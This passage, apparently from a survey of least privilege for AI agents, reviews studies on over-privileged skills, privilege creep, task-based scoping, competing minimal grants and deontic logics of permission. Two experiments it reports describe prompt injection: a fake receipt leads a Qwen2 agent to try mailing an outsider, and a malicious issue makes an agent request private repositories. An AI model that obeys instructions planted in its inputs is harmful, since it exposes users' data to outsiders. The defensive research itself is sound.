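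SkillScope uses a language model, GPT-5.1, to pick out actions that look inconsistent with a skill's stated purpose. It then generates requests that should lead the agent to those actions, runs each request with and without the suspicious action, and has the model compare the two runs. Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. When the model had to judge whether an action was necessary without the two runs, it found 82 and wrongly flagged 25, so testing each request with the action removed helps a good deal.

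They then ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6%. A manual check of 300 flagged skills suggested that about 94% of the flags were right, but it didn't measure how many over-privileged skills SkillScope had missed. Of the 16,743 requests SkillScope generated, 7,033 (42%) triggered an over-privileged action. Those requests were designed to reach suspicious actions, so the 42% doesn't show how often over-privileged actions occur in ordinary use.

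The 9.6% can't be compared with the 99.8% or the 1% either. It is based on what skills do when a particular request triggers them, while the workflow figure is based on the access workflows have, whether or not they use it. A skill could pass Wu and colleagues' test while running under a token that gives access to every repository.

Their last experiment is the best evidence that need depends on the task. They repaired the over-privileged skills in two ways and tested each repair on 249 legitimate tasks. When they deleted the excessive actions, the agent completed only 144 tasks, because an action that was excessive for one request was essential for another. When they rewrote the skills so that each action ran only if the request called for it, the agent completed all 249, and the number of over-privileged cases fell from 472 to 54. However, most of the new restrictions are instructions to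 the agent, and Wu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining cases to the agent missing them. A monitor would not depend on the agent to notice the restrictions.

### How long a permission lasts

A permission can be necessary at ten o'clock and unnecessary at five past. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, study what happens when an agent keeps permissions it has finished with, which they call "privilege creep". They compare four rules for granting them:

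- **Full access:** the agent holds every permission in the system throughout.
- **Static task scope:** the agent receives everything the task will need at the start and keeps it.
- **Accumulation on demand:** the agent receives each permission when a step first needs it, and keeps it.
- **Lease per step:** the agent holds only what the current step needs, and loses it when the step ends.

Their main score adds up the number of unnecessary permissions the agent holds at each step. If *A*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent holds at step *t* and *P*ₜ is the set required for that step, the score is the sum of |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ| over all steps, where |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ| is the number of permissions in *A*ₜ that are not in *P*ₜ.

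Take a task with three steps: read a file, change a setting, send a message. Each needs one permission. Under static task scope the agent holds all three throughout, so two are unnecessary at every step and the score is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Under accumulation it holds one permission, then two, then three, which gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Under a lease per step the score is 0. For full access, suppose the system also has a permission to delete, which the task never uses:

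| Rule | Read | Change setting | Send | Total | Already finished with | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full access** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| **Static task scope** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Accumulation on demand** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Lease per step** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "already finished with" column shows how much of the total is creep. It counts one permission at the second step (reading) and two at the third (reading and changing settings), so it is 3 for every rule except the lease. Granting permissions later halves the total but doesn't reduce creep, which falls only when permissions are taken away.

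Yu and colleagues calculated the same scores for 12 invented workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations. The average totals were 117.33 for full access, 26 for static task scope, 13 for accumulation and 0 for the lease, with creep of 13 under all but the lease. These numbers follow from how they built the workflows. Every step needs exactly one permission that no other step needs, so a task with *n* steps always scores *n*(*n* − 1) under static task scope and half that under accumulation. The full-access score depends on how many other permissions they put in the system. Yu and colleagues say the exercise checks that the measurements behave as intended and does not estimate how much creep real agents have.

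They also ran a small experiment with a real model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mail system. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the approved reply had gone out and told the agent to send a second message to an outsider. The agent tried to send it in all 12 of these runs. It succeeded in the nine where it still had permission to send and failed in the three with a lease per step. It completed the legitimate task every time.

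The result comes from one small model on one workflow, and the three repetitions of each condition came out identically. The attack's timing also favoured the lease, since it came just after permission to send had expired. The software authorises kinds of action but not their details, so an attacker who changed the recipient of the *approved* message would presumably have succeeded under all four rules. The lease worked without mistakes because Yu and colleagues had told the system in advance what each step needed, and they present it as an upper bound on what such a rule could achieve.

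Practical systems tend to set a time limit on permissions instead. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, with a policy specific to each task. If a task takes two minutes, the agent may keep its permissions for most of an hour afterwards.

### Working out permissions from the request

A person or a program has to decide which permissions each task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies settled for assigning permissions by role because nobody had time to change a person's access for every task. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

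Noyan tested this on 600 invented requests to a fictional company with six departments. Each request was labeled with the minimum permissions it required, out of 15. The proposed system combines a fixed limit on each department's permissions, a classifier that predicts permissions from the request, and a few rules against dangerous combinations. The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the requests. Noyan used the other 100 to compare it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model given six examples, and with a simple statistical method based on word frequencies.

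| | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks with a permission wrongly granted** | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| **Tasks with a permission wrongly refused** | 43% | 11% | 21% |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate, because a wrong refusal only stops work, while a wrong grant gives an attacker something to use. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a model fit for real use should make wrong refusals in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision (the share of grants that are correct) of at least 0.90. At its recommended setting, RoBERTa-large reached an average precision of 0.915 but refused something necessary in 21% of tasks. No setting of either language model met both conditions.

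The comparison between roles and tasks is more favourable. Noyan weighted each permission by risk and measured how much of the total risk each method removed, compared with granting all 15 permissions. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Removing permissions the task needs also raises the score, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Still, the classifier's wrong grants made up only a small part of the remaining risk. Noyan's figures imply that even perfect scoping could have removed no more than about 86%.

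The rules against combining permissions show how much it matters whether permissions are set for a task or for a department. One rule withdraws web access from any agent that can also read uploaded files. When the classifier ran first, the rules never took effect, because it had already narrowed each task's permissions. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to the department ceilings, the file rule blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks. All 28 needed web access and none needed to read an uploaded file, but the rule still applied because every department's ceiling included file reading.

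Besides being small, the test included only legitimate requests, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle an attacker. Noyan accepts that it would grant too much if someone had tampered with the task description. The classifier was also tested on the same six departments it was trained on. Some of its errors may come from permissions that are too broad for any classifier to get right. For example, "Read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, and it alone accounted for 34% of the risk from wrong grants at the recommended setting.

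### When the task becomes clear only as it runs

Parkinson and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. An agent may discover what access it needs only while working. If asked to "fix the failing build", the assistant may read the code, find that the problem comes from another repository, and need access there. Permissions chosen from the request would then be too narrow, and permissions that covered every possible fault would be nearly as broad as the role's.

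Noyan's approach can treat such a case as a wrong refusal and let the user approve the missing permission. That keeps the initial grant small, but people are not very careful when they approve permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

They propose letting the set of permissions change during the task. The agent starts with a small baseline and may request more within limits its owner has set. Each extra permission is a lease that ends when a timer runs out or the agent gives it up. Holding one uses up a budget that refills slowly. In their worked example, the assistant first asks to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and asks to write as well, which raises the rate to 14. Six minutes later it finishes and releases both permissions, having used 93 units.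 Asking for both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and left the assistant able to write for more than three times as long.

Such a scheme also has to withstand planted instructions, and Parkinson and colleagues include one in their example. An agent summarising issues reads a malicious one and starts requesting access to private repositories, one a minute. It gets access to eight before the budget runs short, and the Rule of Two prevents it from publishing what it has read. The remaining requests go to the owner as a single question about 22 private repositories, which should look odd during an issue summary. These results come from a short simulation with illustrative numbers. Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether agents would respond to the costs and how well owners would judge the requests that reach them.

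## What "least" means when there are several ways to do a job

Even after a company has decided which job counts, there may be no "least set of privileges" for that job if there is more than one way to do it. Saltzer and Schroeder's phrase implies that one such set exists.

### Four kinds of set

Suppose an agent delivers a weekly report to everyone in a company's online workspace, which has three permissions. The first lets the agent administer the workspace, including putting a document on every member's home page. The second lets it read the address list, and the third lets it send mail. The agent can deliver the report with the administrator permission alone, or it can use the other two together to look up the addresses and mail the report. The mail permission alone is not enough, because the agent starts without any addresses.

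A set of permissions is **sufficient** if the agent can do the job with it. The three permissions here form eight possible sets, five of which are sufficient.

| Sufficient set | Minimal? | Smallest? | Least? |
|---|---|---|---|
| administer | yes | yes | no |
| read addresses, send mail | yes | no | no |
| administer, read addresses | no | no | no |
| administer, send mail | no | no | no |
| all three | no | no | no |

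A sufficient set is **minimal** if removing anything from it makes the job impossible. It is **smallest** if no sufficient set has fewer members, and **least** if it lies inside every other sufficient set. A least set is always minimal and smallest, and a job can have only one, because two least sets would lie inside each other and so be the same set. A smallest set is always minimal, but a minimal set may be much larger than the smallest.

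The example has two minimal sets, the pair and the administrator permission, but no least set, because neither contains the other.

### When a least set exists

A permission is **indispensable** if every sufficient set contains it. Let *I* be the set of indispensable permissions, which is the intersection of the sufficient sets. If the job is possible, a least set exists exactly when *I* is sufficient.

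1. Suppose *I* is sufficient. It contains only what all the sufficient sets share, so it lies inside each of them. That makes it the least set.
2. Suppose there is a least set *L*. It lies inside every sufficient set, so every permission in *L* is indispensable and *L* lies inside *I*. But *L* is also one of the sufficient sets, so it contains every indispensable permission and *I* lies inside *L*. The two sets are therefore the same, and *I* is sufficient because *L* is.

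In the example, the two minimal sets have no permission in common, so *I* is empty. An agent with no permissions can't deliver anything, so there is no least set. If administrators could not put documents on home pages, the agent would have to use mail. *I* would then contain the permissions to read addresses and send mail, which are enough for the job, so they would be the least set.

Adding a second route does not always eliminate the least set. If the agent could also deliver the report by reading addresses, sending mail and editing a calendar, the first route's two permissions would still be in every sufficient set. There is no least set only when neither route's permissions are all included in the other's. In Yu and colleagues' invented workflows, every step needs one particular permission, so each workflow has a least set.

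### Counting names and comparing operations

If the company chooses the set with the fewest permissions, it picks the single administrator permission over the pair. Most companies would think this the worse choice. The count also depends on how the provider has divided up its permissions. If the provider offered "mail a member" as a single permission, the two routes would tie. If it split administration into six permissions and delivering the report required three of them, the pair would be the smaller set. The mail route would allow the agent the same operations in each case.

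Comparing the operations that each set authorises is more informative than counting permissions. Suppose the administrator permission covers six operations: publishing on home pages, reading the address list, sending mail, adding members, removing members and deleting the workspace. The pair covers two of these and nothing else, so it is the least set by this measure, even though it contains more permissions.

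Now suppose that administrators can't send mail from this account. The administrator permission then covers five operations, and the pair covers two, one of which, sending mail, is not among the five. Neither set contains the other, so again there is no least set. Comparing the number of operations doesn't settle the choice, because mail can take anything the agent has read outside the company, whereas home pages are visible only to members. A company worried about leaks has reason to choose the administrator permission, and one worried about somebody deleting the workspace has reason to choose the pair.

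### Finding a minimal set by removal

A reviewer can find a minimal set by starting with a sufficient set, such as all the permissions on offer, and removing permissions one at a time. After each removal, the reviewer tests whether the job is still possible and restores the permission if it isn't. The set that remains after one pass is minimal. With 40 permissions, this takes 40 tests.

The result depends on the order in which permissions are tried. A reviewer who tries removing the administrator permission first can do so, but then has to keep the other two. A reviewer who starts with either of the others ends up with only the administrator permission, which happens in four of the six possible orders. It makes sense to try the most dangerous permissions first, because the first one tried is always removed unless the job can't be done without it.

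The reviewer also has to leave out any permission already found unnecessary while testing the next. A reviewer who puts each one back first will judge all three unnecessary, just as Wu and colleagues' test can when actions are interchangeable.

One pass is enough only if extra permissions never make the job impossible. Suppose the reviewer put back a permission *p* because the job failed without it, and then removed several others. If the job were now possible without *p*, it would still be possible without *p* after the reviewer restored the others. But the job already failed with that set of permissions, so *p* is still needed.

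Real policies can break this assumption. One example is Noyan's rule that withdraws web access from any agent that can read uploaded files. *On Properties of Policy-Based Specifications* (Margheri, Pugliese and Tiezzi, 2015) gives another, a bank where a clerk who holds two conflicting roles can't approve a loan, though one of those roles alone would allow it.

The removal procedure can leave an agent with a permission it doesn't need. Suppose an agent needs only web access for its job, but also holds file reading and a waiver that suspends Noyan's rule. The reviewer first tries removing the waiver. The rule then takes away web access because the agent can also read files, so the job fails and the reviewer restores the waiver. The reviewer then removes file reading and keeps web access. That leaves the agent with the waiver, although web access alone would have been enough. A second pass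 would remove the waiver, but no number of passes helps if two permissions can only be removed together.

### Why a smallest set is hard to find

The obvious way to find a smallest set of permissions is to test every set, but 40 permissions can be combined into more than a trillion sets. No known method is quick in every case, and there is good reason to think none exists.

The reason is that a hard puzzle, the hitting set problem, is a special case. The puzzle gives a list of groups, such as {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*}, and asks for the fewest elements that include at least one from each group. Here the answer is two, for instance *b* and *c*. Any such puzzle becomes a question about permissions if each element is a permission and each group is a step in a job, where any permission in the group is enough for that step. A set of permissions is then sufficient exactly when it includes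 something from every group, so the smallest sufficient set solves the puzzle. A quick method for finding that set would therefore solve every hitting set puzzle quickly. Hitting set is NP-hard, which means that such a method would also give quick methods for a large family of problems for which people have sought them for decades without success.

Removal is quick because it finds only a minimal set, one with nothing left to remove, which may not be the smallest. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with its own narrow permission, and one broad permission covers all ten. The broad permission is a minimal set of one, and the narrow permissions together are a minimal set of ten. Removal can end at either.

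The same difficulty arises when a system bundles permissions into roles. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis*, Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar (2021) study which of her roles a user should activate for a task. Together, the roles must supply every permission the task requires, with a limit on the number of roles, the number of surplus permissions, or both. Earlier work had shown that this problem is NP-hard. Crampton and colleagues show that it is hard in a stronger sense, so any algorithm is very unlikely to be fast whenever the limit is small.

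Their proof uses the fact that, when every permission in the system is required, choosing the fewest roles that cover them all is hitting set in another form. To extend this to surplus permissions, they give each role one useless permission that no other role has. Each activated role then adds exactly one surplus permission, so the number of surplus permissions equals the number of activated roles.

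They also identify an easier case, in which there is no limit on the number of roles and no roles conflict. The user can then activate every role that adds no surplus, and an algorithm only has to try combinations of the remaining roles. If ten roles remain, there are 1,024 combinations to try, regardless of how many roles add no surplus.

Hardness results concern the worst case, and the permission tables that large companies publish seem to be much easier than that. One recent study listed all the minimal grants for thousands of tasks drawn from such tables without ever reaching its preset search limit.

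### How often real tables have no single answer

That study, Xu (2026), *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, uses two tables. Google publishes one of them, which covers 23,852 methods (operations that a program can request) across 517 of its programming interfaces. For each method, the table lists the permissions that authorise it, which Google calls scopes. Any one of the listed scopes is enough, so choosing scopes for a set of methods has the same structure as hitting set. Of the methods that require a scope, 46% list more than one, and one lists 73.

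Microsoft publishes a similar table of 919 permissions for Graph, the interface to its cloud services. Graph has three modes: a program can act for someone with a work account, for someone with a personal account, or in its own name.

Xu defines a task as a fixed set of operations, so an agent cannot choose between, say, mailing a report and publishing it. The only choice is between permissions that authorise the same operations. A grant is a set of permissions, and one grant is smaller than another if the operations it authorises are a proper subset of the other's. A task has no unique least grant when it has two or more minimal grants, none of which is smaller than another.

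No public record shows which tasks agents perform in practice, so Xu built tasks from the tables. On Google, a task is either all the methods for one type of resource or a random selection of methods from the same interface. On Graph, a task is a group of operations whose addresses begin the same way.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | No unique answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Graph, work account** | 493 | 29.8% |
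| **Graph, program in its own name** | 450 | 30.7% |
| **Graph, personal account** | 24 | 33.3% |
| **Google, one type of resource** | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| **Google, two methods at random** | 8,340 | 4.0% |
| **Google, three methods at random** | 8,340 | 3.7% |
| **Google, five methods at random** | 8,340 | 3.4% |

The 33.3% for personal accounts represents only eight tasks. Many of the other tasks without a unique answer repeat the same choices. The 147 work-account tasks involve 51 distinct collections of competing grants, and the 90 Google resource tasks involve 24. The percentages describe the tables and the way Xu grouped them into tasks, so an agent that mostly reads calendars could meet the problem much more or less often.

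One Graph task is close to the report-delivery example. To manage the registrations of other programs, an agent acting for somebody with a work account can hold either `Application.ReadWrite.All` or both `AppRegistration.Create` and `Directory.Read.All`. The single permission allows 243 operations, 153 of which change something. The pair allows 297, but only 20 of them change anything. The single permission is therefore the smaller grant if we count permissions or operations, but the pair is smaller if we count only the operations that change something.

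The competing grants often differ greatly in size. For work accounts on Graph, the widest minimal grant typically authorises 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest, and in 27.5% of the distinct collections the ratio is more than ten. An agent that needs to edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel can hold a grant that authorises six operations or one that authorises 265. The ratios on Google are smaller, with a median of two.

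The existence result shows that a permission is missing in these cases. If two grants are each enough for a task, the operations they share include the whole task. A permission for exactly those shared operations would be smaller than both grants, but the provider doesn't offer it. In principle, Microsoft and Google could remove all these ties by adding permissions. Xu classes between 41% and 67% of the competing pairs as cases of granularity, where typically one grant is a coarse permission over a narrow area and the other is a fine permission over a wide one. A provider could naturally offer an intermediate permission for these pairs. In most of the rest, the two grants reach different services, and the missing permission would have to cover parts of several services that the provider keeps separate.

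A test on a third collection found no such ties in 1,500 tasks from 1,263 other interfaces. This result is weak evidence that those interfaces are better designed, because their published descriptions mostly cover how a program logs in and include little about what it may do afterwards.

### Putting privilege on a scale

Giving every permission a level and choosing the lowest often fails to single out one grant, because competing minimal grants often have the same level. Microsoft assigns almost every Graph permission a `privilegeLevel` from one to four. Xu gave each grant the level of its highest permission, as some tests of AI agents do, and compared competing minimal grants. They tied in 67.4% of pairs with work accounts and 74.4% with programs acting in their own name.

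A tie is defensible for these pairs, since neither grant is smaller than the other. Xu also looked at pairs in which one grant authorises everything the other does and more, so a tie is wrong, and the levels were still equal for about 61% of them in both modes. There were only 100 such pairs in one mode and 72 in the other, but the scale seems too coarse to measure least privilege even where a clear order exists. Counting each distinct pair once removes most of the difference between competing and ordered pairs, which also suggests that coarseness explains more of the ties than incomparability does.

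Permissions at the same level can differ widely in how many operations they allow. `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` can both be used to list and create consent grants, and Microsoft puts both at level four, but the first allows 355 operations and the second allows 11.

Google has no such scale, so Xu adapted one from FORTIS, a benchmark that scores agents on whether they use more privilege than a task needs. Its five levels run from observing to bulk or administrative actions. Three versions of the scale gave both members of a competing pair the same level in 90.7% to 98.7% of pairs on Google. This result looks much worse than Microsoft's mostly because of the scale. A version based only on the type of web request produced similar shares of ties on both platforms, with 92.0% on Google and 92.0% and 89.0% in the two main modes on Microsoft Graph.

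FORTIS avoids the underlying problem because each test is designed to have a unique minimum. Human reviewers still disagreed about seven of 200 sampled answers. As in the report-delivery problem, they mostly disagreed over whether one coarse tool or several fine ones was the true minimum.

The choice between competing grants can depend on what a company wants to avoid. Xu ranked the grants by four simpler measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services they reach, and whether they include any administrative operation. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of pairs on Google, and for 23.4% and 15.7% in the two main modes on Graph. The measures did not conflict for the other pairs. The decision is therefore not always difficult when there is no least set, and most reviewers would easily choose between a grant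 of 11 operations and one of 355.

A test that checks only whether a grant is minimal can miss a poor choice among minimal grants. When Xu offered six AI models a mixture of minimal and larger grants, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. Xu recommends recording which minimal grant an agent chose and showing the alternatives to whoever approves it. Microsoft's table also marks the permission that Microsoft recommends as least privileged for each operation. Xu's study sets those recommendations aside, but a company that follows them is accepting Microsoft's choice among the minimal grants.

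### Minimising a weighted total

"Least" can also mean the lowest total risk rather than the fewest permissions. Each permission gets a weight for its risk, and the least set is the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. If all weights are equal, this is the set with the fewest permissions.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights that can illustrate this, although they use them to set the price of temporary access, not to choose between sets of permissions. Reading has a weight of one, writing three and administering nine. If sending mail counts as writing, the pair in the report example weighs 1 + 3 = 4 and the administrator permission weighs nine, so the pair is least by weight. The administrator permission would again be least if the alternative required reading and three separate kinds of writing, which together weigh ten.

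Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, apply this method to AI agents. Their system sits between an agent and services such as Gmail. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and the system works out the cheapest set of scopes for it. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the system selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The system minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope authorises each planned call. If the user has already granted some scopes, the system keeps those and looks for the cheapest addition. It then asks the user to approve whatever is new.

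A simpler method would take the narrowest scope for each call and combine the results. Zhu and colleagues point out that this may not give the least privilege overall when a call has several possible scopes, as 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar do. The loss may be small in practice. Xu tested 23,448 invented Google workflows and found that taking the narrowest grant at each step gave a minimal grant for the whole workflow in about 99% of them.

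Zhu and colleagues base a scope's cost on the number of calls it authorises. If the cost is simply that number, adding the costs of overlapping scopes counts the shared calls more than once. Suppose a plan needs two scopes that each authorise ten calls, nine of them the same. Together they authorise 11 calls, but their costs add up to 20. A broader scope that authorises those 11 calls and four others has a cost of 15, so the system would choose it over the narrower pair. Basing the cost on the number of distinct calls the scopes authorise together would avoid this.

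That correction would still leave open how much weight to give each kind of call. To read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's database service, an agent can hold a scope that reaches 286 methods, 144 of which change something, or a "read-only" scope that reaches 565, of which Xu counts 61 as changing something. With a weight of one for reading and three for writing, the first scope totals 574 and the second 687, so the first counts as less privilege. With a weight of five for writing, the totals are 862 and 809, so the second does. Google's table gives no basis for deciding whether writing is three or five times as risky as reading.

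Zhu and colleagues leave the choice of those weights to developers and users. Parkinson and colleagues treat the weights as an administrative decision and say that they don't estimate the probability of an attack or the size of a loss. They concede that the absolute values are arbitrary, but argue that the order need not be, since platforms such as GitHub already rank their permissions. An order is enough to compare one permission with another, but whether one administrator permission is worse than four smaller ones depends on the values.

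Earlier proposals had the same difficulty. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested measuring access in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document for one day, in electronic form only. This gives risk a unit, but someone still has to judge how many tokens every other kind of access is worth. Parkinson and colleagues report that the designers of a later scheme for budgeting roles found that having to assign a cost to every task was a barrier.

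### Allowing exactly what is on a list

The third reading starts from a list of what the policy should allow, rather than from a search for a minimum. The policy must allow everything on the list and forbid everything else. Margheri and colleagues give this definition for FACPL, a language for writing access policies. In FACPL, a request is a collection of facts about who is asking, what they want to do, and which resource they want to use.

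Let *R* be the set of requests that are secure under some security property, and let *R*ₐₗₗ be the set of all possible requests. A policy satisfies least privilege with respect to that property if it permits every request in *R* and denies every request in *R*ₐₗₗ \ *R*. For other properties, Margheri and colleagues specify some requests to permit and some to deny, and the policy may do either with the rest, whereas least privilege determines the decision for every request. Least privilege also has no rule of its own in the language, and Margheri and colleagues describe it as a guideline that affects the design of the whole policy.

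The definition is strict enough to catch ordinary mistakes. One draft policy for the bank has two rules. The first lets a clerk read a loan document if the clerk has a high enough clearance, and the second if the clerk is on the document's list of readers. When neither rule applies, the policy returns "not applicable", but the definition requires "deny". Changing the default to "deny" fixes that, but a clerk who passes only one check can still read the document, and the bank wants to require both. The final version allows access only when both rules permit it.

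Every list leads to exactly one set of decisions, so there are no competing minimal sets, but only because whoever wrote the list has already made the choice. If the list for the report agent includes only the requests for looking up addresses and sending mail, the policy has to deny publishing on home pages. If it includes the requests for both routes, the policy has to permit both, and the agent gets more permissions than either minimal set would give it.

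The list also has to describe the job, which a list of secure requests may not do. Under one property that Margheri and colleagues consider, a clerk may read a document if the clerk's clearance is at least as high as the document's level. A policy that permits exactly these requests satisfies their definition with respect to that property. But it lets a senior clerk read nearly every loan application in the bank, which is more than any clerk needs to process a few loans a day. To get least privilege in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, the bank would have to list the requests that each job requires.

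In *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016) derive such a list from the specifications of a European pilot project that lets patients collect prescriptions abroad. The list gives three kinds of access that the policy should authorise. Doctors with the right permissions may write prescriptions, doctors with permission to read may read them, and so may pharmacists. Anything else is forbidden, so a pharmacist can't write a prescription. Their software translates a policy into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to check it against all possible requests, of which there may be infinitely many.

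The solver can find a gap between the policy and the list, but people who understand prescriptions have to write the list. That is feasible for a service with three kinds of access and years of planning. For an agent that receives a new task every few minutes, someone or something would have to produce a complete list for each task. The list could also contain permitted transitions between states instead of requests, as in the logic of Pucella and Weissman.

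## Logics that permit or forbid individual steps

In deontic logic, the formal study of permission, obligation and prohibition, a policy can list permitted transitions, which attaches permission to the individual steps a subject takes. An older approach attaches permission to the resulting states, so an action is permitted if it can end in a good state. This approach needs less information about the system, but it permits some sequences of actions that ought to be forbidden.

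### Judging an action by where it ends

John-Jules Meyer published the best-known logic of this kind in 1988. As Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* (2019), explains, he took an idea from Alan Ross Anderson, who had used a special proposition *V* to mark states in which somebody has violated a rule. Meyer added it to dynamic logic, which describes what is true after a program or some other action has run. In dynamic logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every execution of the action α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. Meyer's definitions are short:

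- α is forbidden if [α]*V*, so that every way of doing α ends in a violation.
- α is permitted if it is not forbidden, which amounts to ⟨α⟩¬*V*. At least one way of doing α ends without a violation.
- α is obligatory if not doing α is forbidden.

Defining obligation caused Meyer a lot of technical trouble, because it is hard to say exactly what "not doing α" is. The definition of permission has a problem with sequences. If α;β means doing α and then β, then in Meyer's logic α;β is permitted exactly when ⟨α⟩(β is permitted), which means that α can be done in a way that leaves β permitted. The first action therefore has to be possible but does not have to be permitted.

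Pucella and Weissman, in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies* (2004), retell a counterexample from van der Meyden's *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* (1996). Nobody may murder the president, and anyone who does so goes to jail. That gives three states:

1. In *s*₀ the president is alive and nobody has broken a rule.
2. The murder leads to *s*₁, where *V* is true.
3. Jail leads to *s*₂, where *V* is false, because a murderer in jail is what the rules call for.

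The murder by itself is forbidden in *s*₀, since it can only lead to *s*₁. But the sequence "murder; jail" is permitted, because it ends in *s*₂, a good state. The logic therefore permits anyone to murder the president, provided they go to jail afterwards. Meyer accepts the objection and gives a version in which the killer opens a door afterwards instead of going to jail.

Treating *s*₂ as a bad state, because the president is still dead, doesn't solve the problem. If the violation never goes away, every action after the murder ends in a violation, so going to jail is forbidden along with everything else. Meyer later worked with Dignum and Wieringa on a scheme that compares the states before and after an action. Under this scheme, the murder makes matters worse and jail makes them better, which seems right. But the sequence as a whole starts and ends without a violation, so the scheme still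 permits it.

Changing how many of an action's executions must lead to a violation for the action to be forbidden doesn't help either. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* compares Meyer's definition with a stricter one, which forbids an action if even one execution leads to a violation, and reports implausible theorems under both. In the murder case, each action has a single outcome, so the two definitions agree.

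The same mistake could occur in a computer system. Suppose the coding assistant copies private code to a public page and deletes the page a minute later. If *V* means "private code is on a public page", the last state contains no violation, so the sequence is permitted, even though anyone could have copied the code during that minute.

### Marking the steps instead

Van der Meyden solves this by marking each transition as either permitted ("green") or forbidden ("red"). A sequence is green only if every transition in it is green. Murder is a red transition, so the sequence "murder; jail" is red even if its last state is good. Going to jail can still be green on its own, so a murderer who goes to jail breaks no further rule.

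In the resulting logic, the Dynamic Logic of Permission, Perm(α)φ means, roughly, that there is a permitted way of doing α that brings about φ. The rule for sequences is now

Perm(α;β)φ ⇔ Perm(α)Perm(β)φ,

so the first action has to be permitted as well as possible. That is the only difference from Meyer's rule that the murder case needs.

Pucella and Weissman give an example of the opposite kind, in which the start and end of a journey are both harmless. Alice may take any single step from school to home, such as cycling or taking a cab. That doesn't mean she may cycle from school to the docks, persuade disreputable people to buy her beer, stagger home and beat up her brother, even though that sequence also begins at school and ends at home.

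Marking transitions takes more work than marking states because someone has to decide about each step. Meyer describes a later system by Sergot and Craven that colours both states and transitions, and requires that a green transition from a green state always leads to a green state. Any step from a good state to a bad one must therefore be red, so someone who has listed the bad states can work out some of the forbidden steps from that list. The murder is one of these steps because it leads from *s*₀ to *s*₁.

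### Some permitted way, or every way

The Dynamic Logic of Permission builds complex actions out of simple ones. Besides α;β, it has α ∪ β, which means doing either α or β, and α\*, which means doing α zero or more times. An execution of an action is one path of transitions that the action could take from the current state.

Pucella and Weissman store the colours in a **policy set**, which is the set of all green transitions. Every transition outside it is red. (They also add operators that change the policy set in the middle of a formula, which van der Meyden's logic lacks.) For a given state *s* and a given policy set, the truth conditions are:

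- ⟨α⟩φ is true if at least one execution of α from *s* ends in a state where φ is true.
- Perm(α)φ is true if at least one *green* execution of α from *s* ends in a state where φ is true.
- FreePerm(α)φ is true if *every* execution of α from *s* that ends in a state where φ is true is green.

Their example has three states. In *s*₁ Alice wants a file. She can download it from the network, which leads to *s*₂, or copy it from a disk, which leads to *s*₃. The policy restricts use of the network, so only the step from *s*₁ to *s*₃ is in the policy set. "Has the file" is true in *s*₂ and *s*₃. In *s*₁ the two operators then give these results:

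| Action | Executions that get the file | Perm | FreePerm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **copy** | one, green | true | true |
| **download** | one, red | false | false |
| **download ∪ copy** | one green, one red | true | false |

Perm and FreePerm differ in the last row. Perm is true because Alice has a legitimate way to get the file by downloading or copying, but FreePerm is false because one of the ways she could get it is not legitimate.

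The model needs separate states for the two versions of the file because a policy set contains pairs of states, not names of actions. If downloading and copying both led to a single state, "Alice has the file", they would be the same pair, and the policy would have to permit both or neither. Setting different rules for two actions therefore requires states detailed enough to distinguish their results.

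Repetition works the same way. Suppose the coding assistant reads a project's issues one at a time and the policy forbids the seventh read. Perm(read\*)(six issues read) is true, but Perm(read\*)(seven issues read) is false, because every path to the seventh issue includes a red step.

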